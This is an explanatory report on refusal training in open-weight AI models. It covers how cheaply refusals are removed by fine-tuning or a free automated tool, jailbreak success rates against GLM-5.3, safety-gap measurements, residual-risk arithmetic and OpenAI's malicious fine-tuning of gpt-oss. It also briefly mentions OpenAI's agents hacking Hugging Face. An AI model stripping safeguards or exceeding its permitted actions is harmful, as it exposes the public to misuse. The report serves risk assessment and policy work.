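# Refusal training in open-weight AI models as their capabilities rise

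## What is refusal training, and how cheaply can it be removed from an open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own or rented machines, and modify it. Closed-weight models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on computers under the developer's control, and the public can use them only through a website, an app or a programming interface. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison of the two by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the terms in this sense.

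Developers of both kinds commonly use refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or with breaking into a computer. But anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can change it so that it stops refusing and keeps its abilities. This change, here called refusal removal, costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. How much protection refusals give therefore depends heavily on what the model could help someone do without them.

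### Weights, pretraining and post-training

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind a chatbot, takes in text as a series of short pieces and repeatedly calculates which piece should come next until it has produced an answer. The weights are the numbers used in that calculation. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes of storage (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The model's knowledge of chemistry, its programming skill and its habit of declining certain questions are all stored in the same weights, with no separate list of facts or forbidden subjects.

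Training sets a model's weights in two phases. In pretraining, the first and largest phase, the model predicts each next piece of text in an enormous body of general writing, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. A model that predicts text about chemistry well has learned a good deal of chemistry. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant because it has not been specifically trained to answer questions.

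Post-training covers everything the developer does to the model's weights after that. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, sets it tasks and rewards success. This shapes how the model behaves and also adds a lot of skill. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. For example, Z.ai had its next model, GLM-5.3, practise cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

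Refusal training is one part of post-training. In outline, the developer gathers requests the model should refuse and similar ones it should answer, then trains the model to respond differently to each group. The second group matters because dangerous and ordinary requests often look alike. Z.ai said it had designed the protections on GLM-5.3 to distinguish malicious activity from bug fixing, cybersecurity teaching and authorised security testing, the journalists Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026. A model that also refused the legitimate requests would be useless to the people who defend computer systems.

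Developers differ widely in which requests they train models to refuse, and some models refuse little even before anyone tampers with them. SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called GLM-5.2's safeguards "mixed", but also found that they allowed help with developing exploits, which are programs that use a security flaw to break into a system. These results depend on the requests chosen, since a model may refuse a blunt request to attack a hospital and still carry out, step by step, a technical task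 that would serve the same end.

### What a download leaves behind

On a hosted model, refusal training is one safeguard among several. Z.ai described three on GLM-5.3: a system that screens risky requests, a system that monitors the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs automated screening for hacking and biological weapons on its closed models and can shut down accounts, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Such screening can also hinder honest users. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of AI models, had to investigate a hack by OpenAI's agents. Questions about the incident set off the security filters on closed models, so Hugging Face used an open model instead.

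If one of these layers fails, another may still limit the misuse. When someone finds a wording that gets past a hosted model's refusals, the screening system may still catch the request. If it does not, the conversation may leave a record, the developer can close the account, and a later update can block that wording for everyone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse and, as a last resort, switch the model off.

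A downloaded copy of a model runs on somebody else's machine, and nothing obliges that person to keep a filter in front of it or report back to the developer. The developer can publish a better-protected version later, but the old files will still work. Z.ai's screening and monitoring protect only its own service. Its third safeguard, refusal training, is part of the weights, and whoever downloads them can alter it. Baptista and Chen reported that critics of the release said the safeguards on GLM-5.3 become harder to enforce once the weights are out.

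This explains two seemingly contradictory descriptions of the same release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its protections. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report from Anthropic, that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". The independent writer Vonk (2026) observed in *Open weights, no brakes* that these can both be true, because whatever refusals Z.ai built in during those weeks turned out to be removable.

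Closed models can also lose their protections. Some providers let customers train a private version of a hosted model, and Toh and Jain cite an experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which this service was enough to remove a closed model's protections. However, the provider can notice the attempt and withdraw the altered version, whereas the developer of an open-weight model will probably never learn that someone has altered it.

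Developers accept this loss of control because publishing weights has real benefits. People can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to a neglected language or a specialised field, inspect it, and build on it without depending on a few companies. Even Toh and Jain, who oppose releasing the weights of the most capable systems, agree that these benefits easily outweigh the lost controls when a model can do little harm.

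### Why refusals can go while abilities stay

Refusal training changes whether a model answers but leaves its knowledge largely intact. A typical training example pairs a dangerous request with a short refusal, and training adjusts the model's weights to make such refusals more likely for similar requests. Nothing in the example trains the model to lose the underlying facts.

Developers would seldom want a model to lose the knowledge that could be misused. A poisoner and a pharmacology student need some of the same chemistry, and a programmer who repairs a security flaw has to understand how an attacker would use it. A model also needs some of this knowledge to refuse well, because one that knew nothing about explosives would have trouble telling a dangerous question about them from a harmless one. After refusal training, the weights hold both the knowledge and a learned tendency to withhold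 it in certain situations, and refusal removal takes away that tendency.

The low cost of removing refusal training is evidence that the training doesn't erase a model's knowledge. For a small sum, people got a model that answers and still does well on tests. If the knowledge had been erased, they would have had to teach the model the subject again. Toh and Jain, reviewing this research, call safety behaviour of this kind shallow. They also cite work by Qi and colleagues, who found that further training on harmless material can weaken it too. A business that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents may therefore lose part of the safeguard without meaning to.

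Refusals are fragile because some people want to remove them and the model works well without them. Other things a developer adds late in training are not necessarily as easy to remove. GLM-5.3 also practiced cybersecurity tasks during post-training, but a person who wants to misuse the model has every reason to keep the resulting skill. Researchers are also trying safeguards that resist tampering or keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights in the first place, and the argument above does not apply to those in the same way.

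### The price of removal

The best-known early figure comes from 2023, when Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight chat model from Meta with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing. Toh and Jain cite this result together with a similar one on the 13-billion-weight version. Llama 2 is now obsolete, and these results don't establish whether larger models with more elaborate training are harder to change.

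Vonk reports that Anthropic researchers removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals in work from September 2026. This took about 2,200 hours of computing time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that a team with previous experience would need closer to 600 hours, or about $1,200. GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% afterwards. Its score on science questions did not drop.

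Removing refusals has become more expensive in dollars since 2023, but GLM-5.3 has more than ten times as many weights as Llama 2-Chat 70B. For each billion weights, removal cost less than $3 for Llama 2-Chat and about $6 in Anthropic's first attempt on GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's estimate for an experienced team is about $1.60. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is an upper bound, the second an actual bill and the third an estimate, but it provides no evidence that three years of progress in AI have made refusals harder to remove. A small criminal group could afford either total, as could many individuals.

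Testing a model on science questions is a convenient way to check that the change has not damaged it in general, but a model could still answer them well after losing some of its ability to carry out long technical tasks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, as Vonk points out, because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. That is a reason to read the company's recommendations with care, but a weaker reason to doubt the measurements, which agree with what academic researchers found on other models years earlier.

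An attacker may not need to remove the refusals. Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 in simulated attacks and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. According to Vonk, Anthropic tried three techniques, 50 times each. Anyone who can send a model a message can use the one that succeeded 64% of the time, and Claude models refused it. The other two, which succeeded 92% and 100% of the time, require a degree of control over the model that Anthropic does not give its customers. The difference in results is therefore partly due to better refusal training at Anthropic and partly due to outsiders' lack of access to Claude's weights.

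Most people would have to pay less than even $1,200, because once one person has paid to remove a model's refusals and published the result, everyone else can download it. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Licences rarely prevent this. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone alter the files and pass them on. Public libraries now hold millions of models, many of them variants of a fairly small number of originals, and Toh and Jain note that it becomes harder to say who is responsible for a variant each time somebody alters and re-uploads it. They add that people can learn little about these variants from a safety test of the original, and nobody has to test the variants before people use them.

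Once one person removes a model's refusal training and shares the modified version, others can use it without repeating the work. If each of them had to remove the training separately, a cost of $1,200 would deter many. Because they don't, raising the cost to $12,000 or even $120,000 would achieve little as long as one capable person or group remained willing to pay it and share the result.

The barrier to running GLM-5.3 is higher than the barrier to removing its refusals. According to Spheron, a company that rents out computing power, the standard version takes up about 743 gigabytes of memory and runs on eight recent data-centre GPUs, while a compressed version made by outside users runs on four. Few people own such equipment, but many can rent it. At about $2 per GPU-hour, the price implied by Anthropic's bill for removing the refusals, eight GPUs would cost about $16 an hour, or a little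 under $400 a day, though the newest chips may cost more. That is enough to deter people who are only curious, but it would hardly deter a criminal group that expected to earn money from an attack. Unlike the cost of removing refusals, each group has to pay this cost itself.

Refusal training on an open-weight model therefore stops people who will not look for an altered copy or cannot find the hardware to run one. That may be enough for a model whose worst possible use is a minor nuisance, but it is clearly not enough for one that could guide its user through an attack on a power grid. Developers and governments now have to decide how dangerous a model's abilities can become before a safeguard this easy to remove is no longer enough.

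## How does the protection that refusals give change as a model grows more capable?

Refusals are useful if they prevent harm that would otherwise happen, but they are sufficient only if the remaining harm is small enough to accept. A developer's report that its model declines 95% of harmful requests is some evidence that the refusals are useful, but very little evidence that they are sufficient. As a model grows more capable, its refusals can prevent more harm than before and still stop being sufficient, because the harm they don't prevent can grow even faster.

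### Adding up the harm that remains

Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after a safeguard has done its work. A simple way to estimate it is to divide the people who would misuse a model into two groups. Casual misusers ask for something harmful and usually give up when the model declines. Determined misusers go looking for an altered copy, or make one. Adding up what each group would still do gives:

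R = n₁(1 − s₁)h₁ + n₂(1 − s₂)h₂

R is the residual risk, and the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the casual and determined groups. For each group, n is the number of people, s is the share whom refusals stop, and h is the average harm each person would do if nothing stopped them. The average takes probability into account, so someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing 10 million units of harm counts for 10,000 units.

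h should include only marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a six-point framework for this, in which an analyst establishes the existing level of a threat before assessing what an open model adds to it. If a person could do the same damage with a search engine or last year's model, h is close to zero, however alarming the new model's answers look. When releases follow one another quickly, though, four models that each add 300 units of harm would each pass a limit of 1,000 but exceed it together. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, warn of this and advise developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

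Refusals stop being enough when R exceeds T, the level of harm that a developer or a society will tolerate. The capability level at which this happens is the crossover. T depends on both judgement and circumstances. Tse and colleagues tie it to a society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm done with AI, so the same model could be acceptable in one country but not in another. Some of this resilience could instead be counted in h, since an attack does less damage where people patch their software quickly. Open release can strengthen defences, though Tse and colleagues note that this lowers the overall risk only if defences improve faster than attackers gain from the same models.

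### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 casual and 10 determined people would misuse a model, and that refusals stop 95% of the casual group and 5% of the determined group. Suppose also that these figures are the same for a weak model and a strong one, and that only the harm each person could do differs.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per casual misuser (h₁) | 1 | 2 |
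| Harm per determined misuser (h₂) | 2 | 10,000 |
| Total harm without refusals | 1,020 | 102,000 |
| Remaining harm from casual misusers | 50 | 100 |
| Remaining harm from determined misusers | 19 | 95,000 |
| Residual risk (R) | 69 | 95,100 |
| Harm prevented | 951 (93%) | 6,900 (7%) |

With the weak model, nearly all the potential harm comes from casual misusers, and refusals work well on them. With the strong model, refusals prevent about seven times as much harm, but 93% of the potential harm remains. Refusals work as well on each group as they did with the weak model. The percentage prevented fell because it is an average of s₁ and s₂, weighted by how much harm each group could do. As the determined group comes to account for almost all of the potential harm, that average falls towards 5%.

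With the strong model, refusals prevent 6,900 units of harm, and 5,000 of those would have come from the determined group, even though refusals stop only one in twenty of that group. A safeguard that rarely works can still be worth having when each success prevents a great deal of harm. The example therefore gives reason not to rely on refusal training alone for a dangerous model, but no reason to abandon it.

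Much depends on the assumption that h₂ rises 5,000-fold while h₁ only doubles. This is somewhat plausible, since someone who gives up after one refusal probably won't spend months on a laboratory procedure or a network intrusion either, and so gains little from a model that could guide them through one. But the assumption may not hold for models that do most of the work themselves. If a casual request can start a long and competent attack, h₁ will rise steeply as well.

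### Where the crossover lies

Suppose the tolerated level T is 1,000 and h₁ is 2. The casual misusers whom refusals fail to stop do 100 units of harm, so the determined group can do up to 900 before the total exceeds T. Refusals fail to stop 95% of the 10 people in that group, so each unit of h₂ adds 9.5 units to the residual risk. The crossover is therefore at an h₂ of 900 ÷ 9.5, or about 95.

At that point refusals still prevent about two-thirds of the harm, cutting it from roughly 2,950 to 1,000, but there is no margin left.

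Improving the model's refusals until they stopped every casual misuser would move the crossover only from 95 to about 105. Cutting the determined group's remaining harm by 90% would move it to about 947. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model might achieve this, as might better defences in the outside world. Past a certain capability, then, further work on how the unaltered model responds to ordinary users adds very little protection.

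By the same arithmetic, a capability can be acceptable in a hosted model but not in an open-weight one. Suppose screening and account checks on a hosted model stopped 90% of determined misusers. Each unit of h₂ would then add 1 to the residual risk instead of 9.5, and the crossover would be at 900. Tse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the numbers. They recommend that developers treat an open-weight model as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower capability level than a closed one, and judge it by what a well-resourced group could get out of it after altering it.

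Casual misusers alone can also cause the crossover. If shared copies without refusals became so convenient that s₁ fell from 0.95 to 0.5, the casual group would do 1,000 units of harm and use up all of T. The same would happen if s₁ stayed at 0.95 and a more capable model raised h₁ from 2 to 20.

### What the Safety Gap Toolkit measured

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, partly checks this pattern on real models by comparing them before and after refusal removal. It covers two open-weight families, Meta's Llama-3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion).

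They measured each model's accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to weapons and attacks. The researchers counted whichever of the four options the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so they got an answer even when the model would have declined to give one. They also measured compliance, the share of openly dangerous requests that the model went along with. One AI model wrote 1,111 such requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and another judged whether each response complied.

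The researchers multiplied accuracy by compliance to get a score between 0 and 1, which they call effective dangerous capability. A model scores 0 if it refuses every request, however accurate it is, or if all its answers are wrong. The researchers also made altered versions of the models, using further training to remove their refusals. The safety gap is the altered version's score minus the original's. The table gives the results for biology, with scores calculated from the published rates.

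| Model | Accuracy | Complied, original | Complied, altered | Score, original | Score, altered | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
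| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 81% | 20% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues concluded that the gap widens as models get larger. This holds overall in both families, but not at every step. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 has a smaller gap than the 8-billion one because the original already complied with 18% of the requests. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the work, the same researchers wrote more cautiously that the gap "often widens".

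The gap between the original and altered models grew for different reasons in the two families. The original Llama models mostly refused at every size, so their gap grew because the altered versions became more capable. The small Qwen models hardly refused at all, so removing refusals changed little. More than half of the growth in Qwen's gap between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights comes from the larger original model refusing more. A wide gap can therefore be a sign of good refusal training, since it measures how useful the refusals are while they are in place. Whether refusals are sufficient protection depends on the altered model's score, which rose in both families, from 0.33 to 0.68 in Llama and from 0.23 to 0.77 in Qwen.

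Removing refusals barely affected accuracy, except in the smallest Qwen model. However, retraining lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 22 percentage points in the 1-billion-weight Llama model and by 5 in the 405-billion-weight model, the smallest drop. A second method, which requires no further training, barely reduced quality and raised compliance with biology requests to 98% or more in every model of at least 7 billion weights on which it worked. The researchers could not apply it successfully to the largest Llama or the smallest Qwen.

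These results support the direction of the worked example but cannot show where the crossover falls. The models are old, and the test only measures whether a model can pick the right answer from four options. The harm a determined group could do depends on whether the model can help them through months of practical difficulties, or carry out an intrusion by itself. The score also cannot rise above 1, whereas h₂ has no upper limit. Llama's largest model already scored 85% in biology, so a far more dangerous model could score only a few points higher. A model that knew nothing and always guessed would still score about 25%.

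The researchers acknowledge that the score may overstate the danger, because a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. They could check whether a model complied with a dangerous request but not whether its help would have worked, because those requests came without correct answers. Neither model family had safeguards designed to resist tampering, and two families are too few to establish a general rule.

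### People who are neither casual nor determined

The formula simplifies by using two groups, whereas Tse and colleagues distinguish four: ordinary users, who rely on tools that others have published; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams; and well-resourced actors whose money and expertise match those of the model's developer. They consider the interaction between these groups more important than any one group, because professional teams can supply ordinary users with altered copies of the model.

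Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes a potential attacker by six attributes rather than by fixed group: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. This exposes a weakness in the two-group formula, which assumes that the people able to get round refusals are also the people able to do great harm. A hobbyist may know how to alter a language model so that it stops refusing but have no idea how to grow a bacterium, while a trained microbiologist with bad intentions may never have altered a model. If the hobbyist shares a copy of the altered model, the microbiologist can use it without knowing how to make one.

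People like this can shift the crossover considerably. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are also 50 people who could each do 20 units of harm and that refusals stop 80% of them. They add 200 to the residual risk, and the crossover falls from 95 to about 74. If a convenient altered copy of the model meant that refusals stopped only 20% of them, they would add 800, and the crossover would fall to about 11, even with s₁ and s₂ unchanged. An estimate that considers only novices and experts could miss this shift.

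### How many people do refusals stop?

The 95% in the example is probably too high. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a measurement, a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find.

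Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a wish to cause harm, and with 42% when the same requests stated a research purpose instead. With these rates as rough values for 1 − s₁ in the worked example, the crossover would fall from 95 to about 69 for people who state their harmful intent and to about 17 for people who hide it behind a research purpose.

That substitution is crude, because refusing a request doesn't necessarily stop the person making it. Each request in the pilot was a single message, whereas a real person can rephrase and try again. On the other hand, many people who get an answer will never act on it. The 27 models also included four closed ones and two from which someone had deliberately removed the refusals. To estimate s₁ properly, researchers would have to follow what people do after a model refuses their request, which is much harder than counting refusals.

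Refusals also vary by subject. In Hadley's pilot, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. For hacking, s₁ may be close to zero even in some unaltered models, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. A single value of s₁ for a whole model would hide these differences, so an assessor would have to calculate R separately for each kind of harm.

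### When removal gets easier

Altered copies are already common. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a 10a Labs survey of Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, counted 3,471 original models from which somebody had removed the refusals. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed versions that are easier to run. An AI model did the sorting and no human checked its accuracy, so the totals are approximate.

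The survey also shows that production of altered models rose after refusal removal was automated. Until November 2025, removing refusals required a working knowledge of a model's internals. A free tool then made it take very little work. People had produced about 89 altered models a month over the previous 22 months, and they produced about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool accounted for a little over half of new altered models in early 2026, so production by other means seems to have grown too.

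A larger supply of altered models does not necessarily lead to more use. 10a Labs also counted new applications built on altered models, which rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. It classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The growth picked up in mid-2025, before the tool existed, and coincided with improvements in a service that makes models easy to install. Ease of installation may therefore lower s₁ more than the number of altered models does.

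So far, this convenience applies mostly to models with modest abilities. About 41% of the altered models have between 3 billion and 8 billion weights, small enough for a laptop or a home graphics card. The cost of hardware still keeps many casual misusers away from the largest models, so s₁ may stay higher for these models than the number of shared copies suggests. But this protection could disappear quickly, because size is what Hadley calls a logistics barrier, which falls as soon as somebody with enough computing power offers an altered model as an online service. 10a Labs found a company already selling access to some altered models this way.

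Determined misusers gain less from easier removal, because refusals hardly stop them now. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so protections against tampering can only make removal more laborious. Hadley is less certain about the very largest models, where removal can fail or damage performance, but also cites a demonstration of removal on a model with a trillion weights. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 is further evidence that size alone does not keep s₂ high.

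Capable AI agents may further lower the barrier to removing refusals by doing the technical work for people who lack the skill. Tse and colleagues report that a model can already supply part of what an attacker needs to undo its own safeguards. The evidence that agents could do all of the work is indirect and comes mainly from the effect of ordinary automation. In the worked example, an agent that made removal effortless for the determined group would reduce s₂ from 0.05 to zero and move the crossover only from 95 to 90. The effect would be much larger if the agent also removed safeguards for people who now give up when a model refuses.

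## How can a developer tell whether refusals are still enough before releasing weights?

Anyone who downloads a model can cheaply remove its refusals, so a developer learns little about the danger of the weights by testing the model with its refusals in place. A better test measures what the model can do without them. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company tested it both ways, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). On detailed questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer. After they removed the refusals and gave it extra training in biology, it scored above their baseline for human experts.

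A developer can publish a model's weights if the model could do only a tolerable amount of harm without refusals, even though the refusals won't last. A model that could do more harm needs other safeguards, but publishing the weights removes nearly all of them.

The test amounts to setting s₁ and s₂, the shares of misusers whom refusals stop, to zero in the formula for residual risk. For the strong model in the worked example, the estimate rises only from 95,100 units of harm to 102,000. For the weak model, it rises from 69 to 1,020, just over the tolerated level of 1,000. The test would therefore reject a model whose refusals work well on nearly everyone likely to misuse it. That makes it too strict for minor, common harms, where casual misusers do most of the damage. It suits catastrophic harms better, because determined misusers account for most of that risk.

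### Capability thresholds

Developers usually set a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards. They don't usually calculate residual risk, because nobody can count in advance the people who would misuse a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of ability it tracks. Both concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

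In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what that person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations. Critical is a considerably higher threshold, which covers, for example, a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or one that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

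This wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still using it in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) contains the company's first Critical rating, for the hacking ability of its hosted model Astra. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, repeats both definitions of High almost word for word as the middle of three tiers. It sets a much lower threshold for the harm itself, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

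A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. The *Preparedness Framework* lists three arguments a team can make that its safeguards are good enough: that the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to trick it, that monitoring would catch misusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. None of these works well once the weights are public, because attackers can remove the refusals and there may be no host to monitor users or check who has access. The framework doesn't ban publishing a High model outright, but it is hard to see how a team could show that its safeguards were good enough. The decision to release weights therefore depends on whether the model is still below High after an attacker has modified it. For this reason, the framework tells testers to fine-tune a model (train it further) if OpenAI plans to release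 its weights.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework, points out that the definition of High doesn't make clear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a biological or chemical threat, or all of them. Those readings differ by a factor of 10,000, which could easily decide whether a release is tolerable. It also calls the cybersecurity threshold vague. In practice, OpenAI sets scores on automated tests in advance, which it calls indicative thresholds. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges those scores together with other evidence, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

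### What OpenAI did to gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion weights, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025. Wallace and colleagues note that developers of other recent open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace's team instead fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as a capable attacker would, to see how harmful it could become in the worst case. They call this method malicious fine-tuning.

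The attacker they had in mind has technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That is far more than the few thousand dollars that refusal removal costs. The money pays for a more ambitious kind of attack, and the study covers both kinds:

- **Removing the refusals.** After further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as before on general science questions.
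- **Raising the dangerous ability itself.** The team also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with a web browser to look things up, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. They used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods.

They then compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had already judged to be below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what a determined person might get out of the hosted model. They also compared the results with the best competing open-weight models at the time: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers.

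The biology tests mostly use harmless questions about skills that someone making a weapon would also need. The table combines the study's comparisons with the expert baselines in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert baseline | Did the biology version reach it? | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Yes | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
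| Multiple-choice questions on little-known and hands-on knowledge | 80% | No | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | No | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | No | Lower | Clearly higher |

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. It comes from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, and in the model card, which covers the released version, o3 scores highest on that test too. In four further tests run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the fine-tuned model did on average about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

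Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and giving the model a browser. This suggests that an attacker with much less money might achieve much of the same improvement, since removing refusals is cheap and many people can connect a model to a search tool. The expensive extra training did not bring the model to expert level at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though it included material aimed at that weakness.

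The fine-tuning improved hacking ability very little. The team tested the models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text, and on five simulated networks, in which an attacker must carry out a series of steps. On professional-level challenges, the version fine-tuned for hacking did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. None of the other methods the team tried added more than four percentage points.

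Wallace and colleagues explain that removing refusals could not help because the original model never refused any of the hacking tasks. The browser hardly helped, and the model did not try it in 74% of attempts. Mostly the model failed for reasons unrelated to security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or gave up too early on approaches that were working. Retrying would have helped, but they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker searching published code for flaws on their own computers might tolerate that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network probably could not.

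OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The researchers also found that at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download, but would not significantly advance it. Both findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

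OpenAI acknowledges several of the study's weaknesses. It fine-tuned only its own model and tested competitors' models unmodified, so gpt-oss probably looks stronger against them than it should. That makes the finding of a small added risk more convincing, but it also means that nobody had measured what an attacker could get out of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 by fine-tuning them. The team used basic tools and had limited specialist training data. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, and an attacker might gain something by putting it back, which the team did not try. All of these weaknesses would make the real worst case somewhat worse than the measured one.

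### What METR checked

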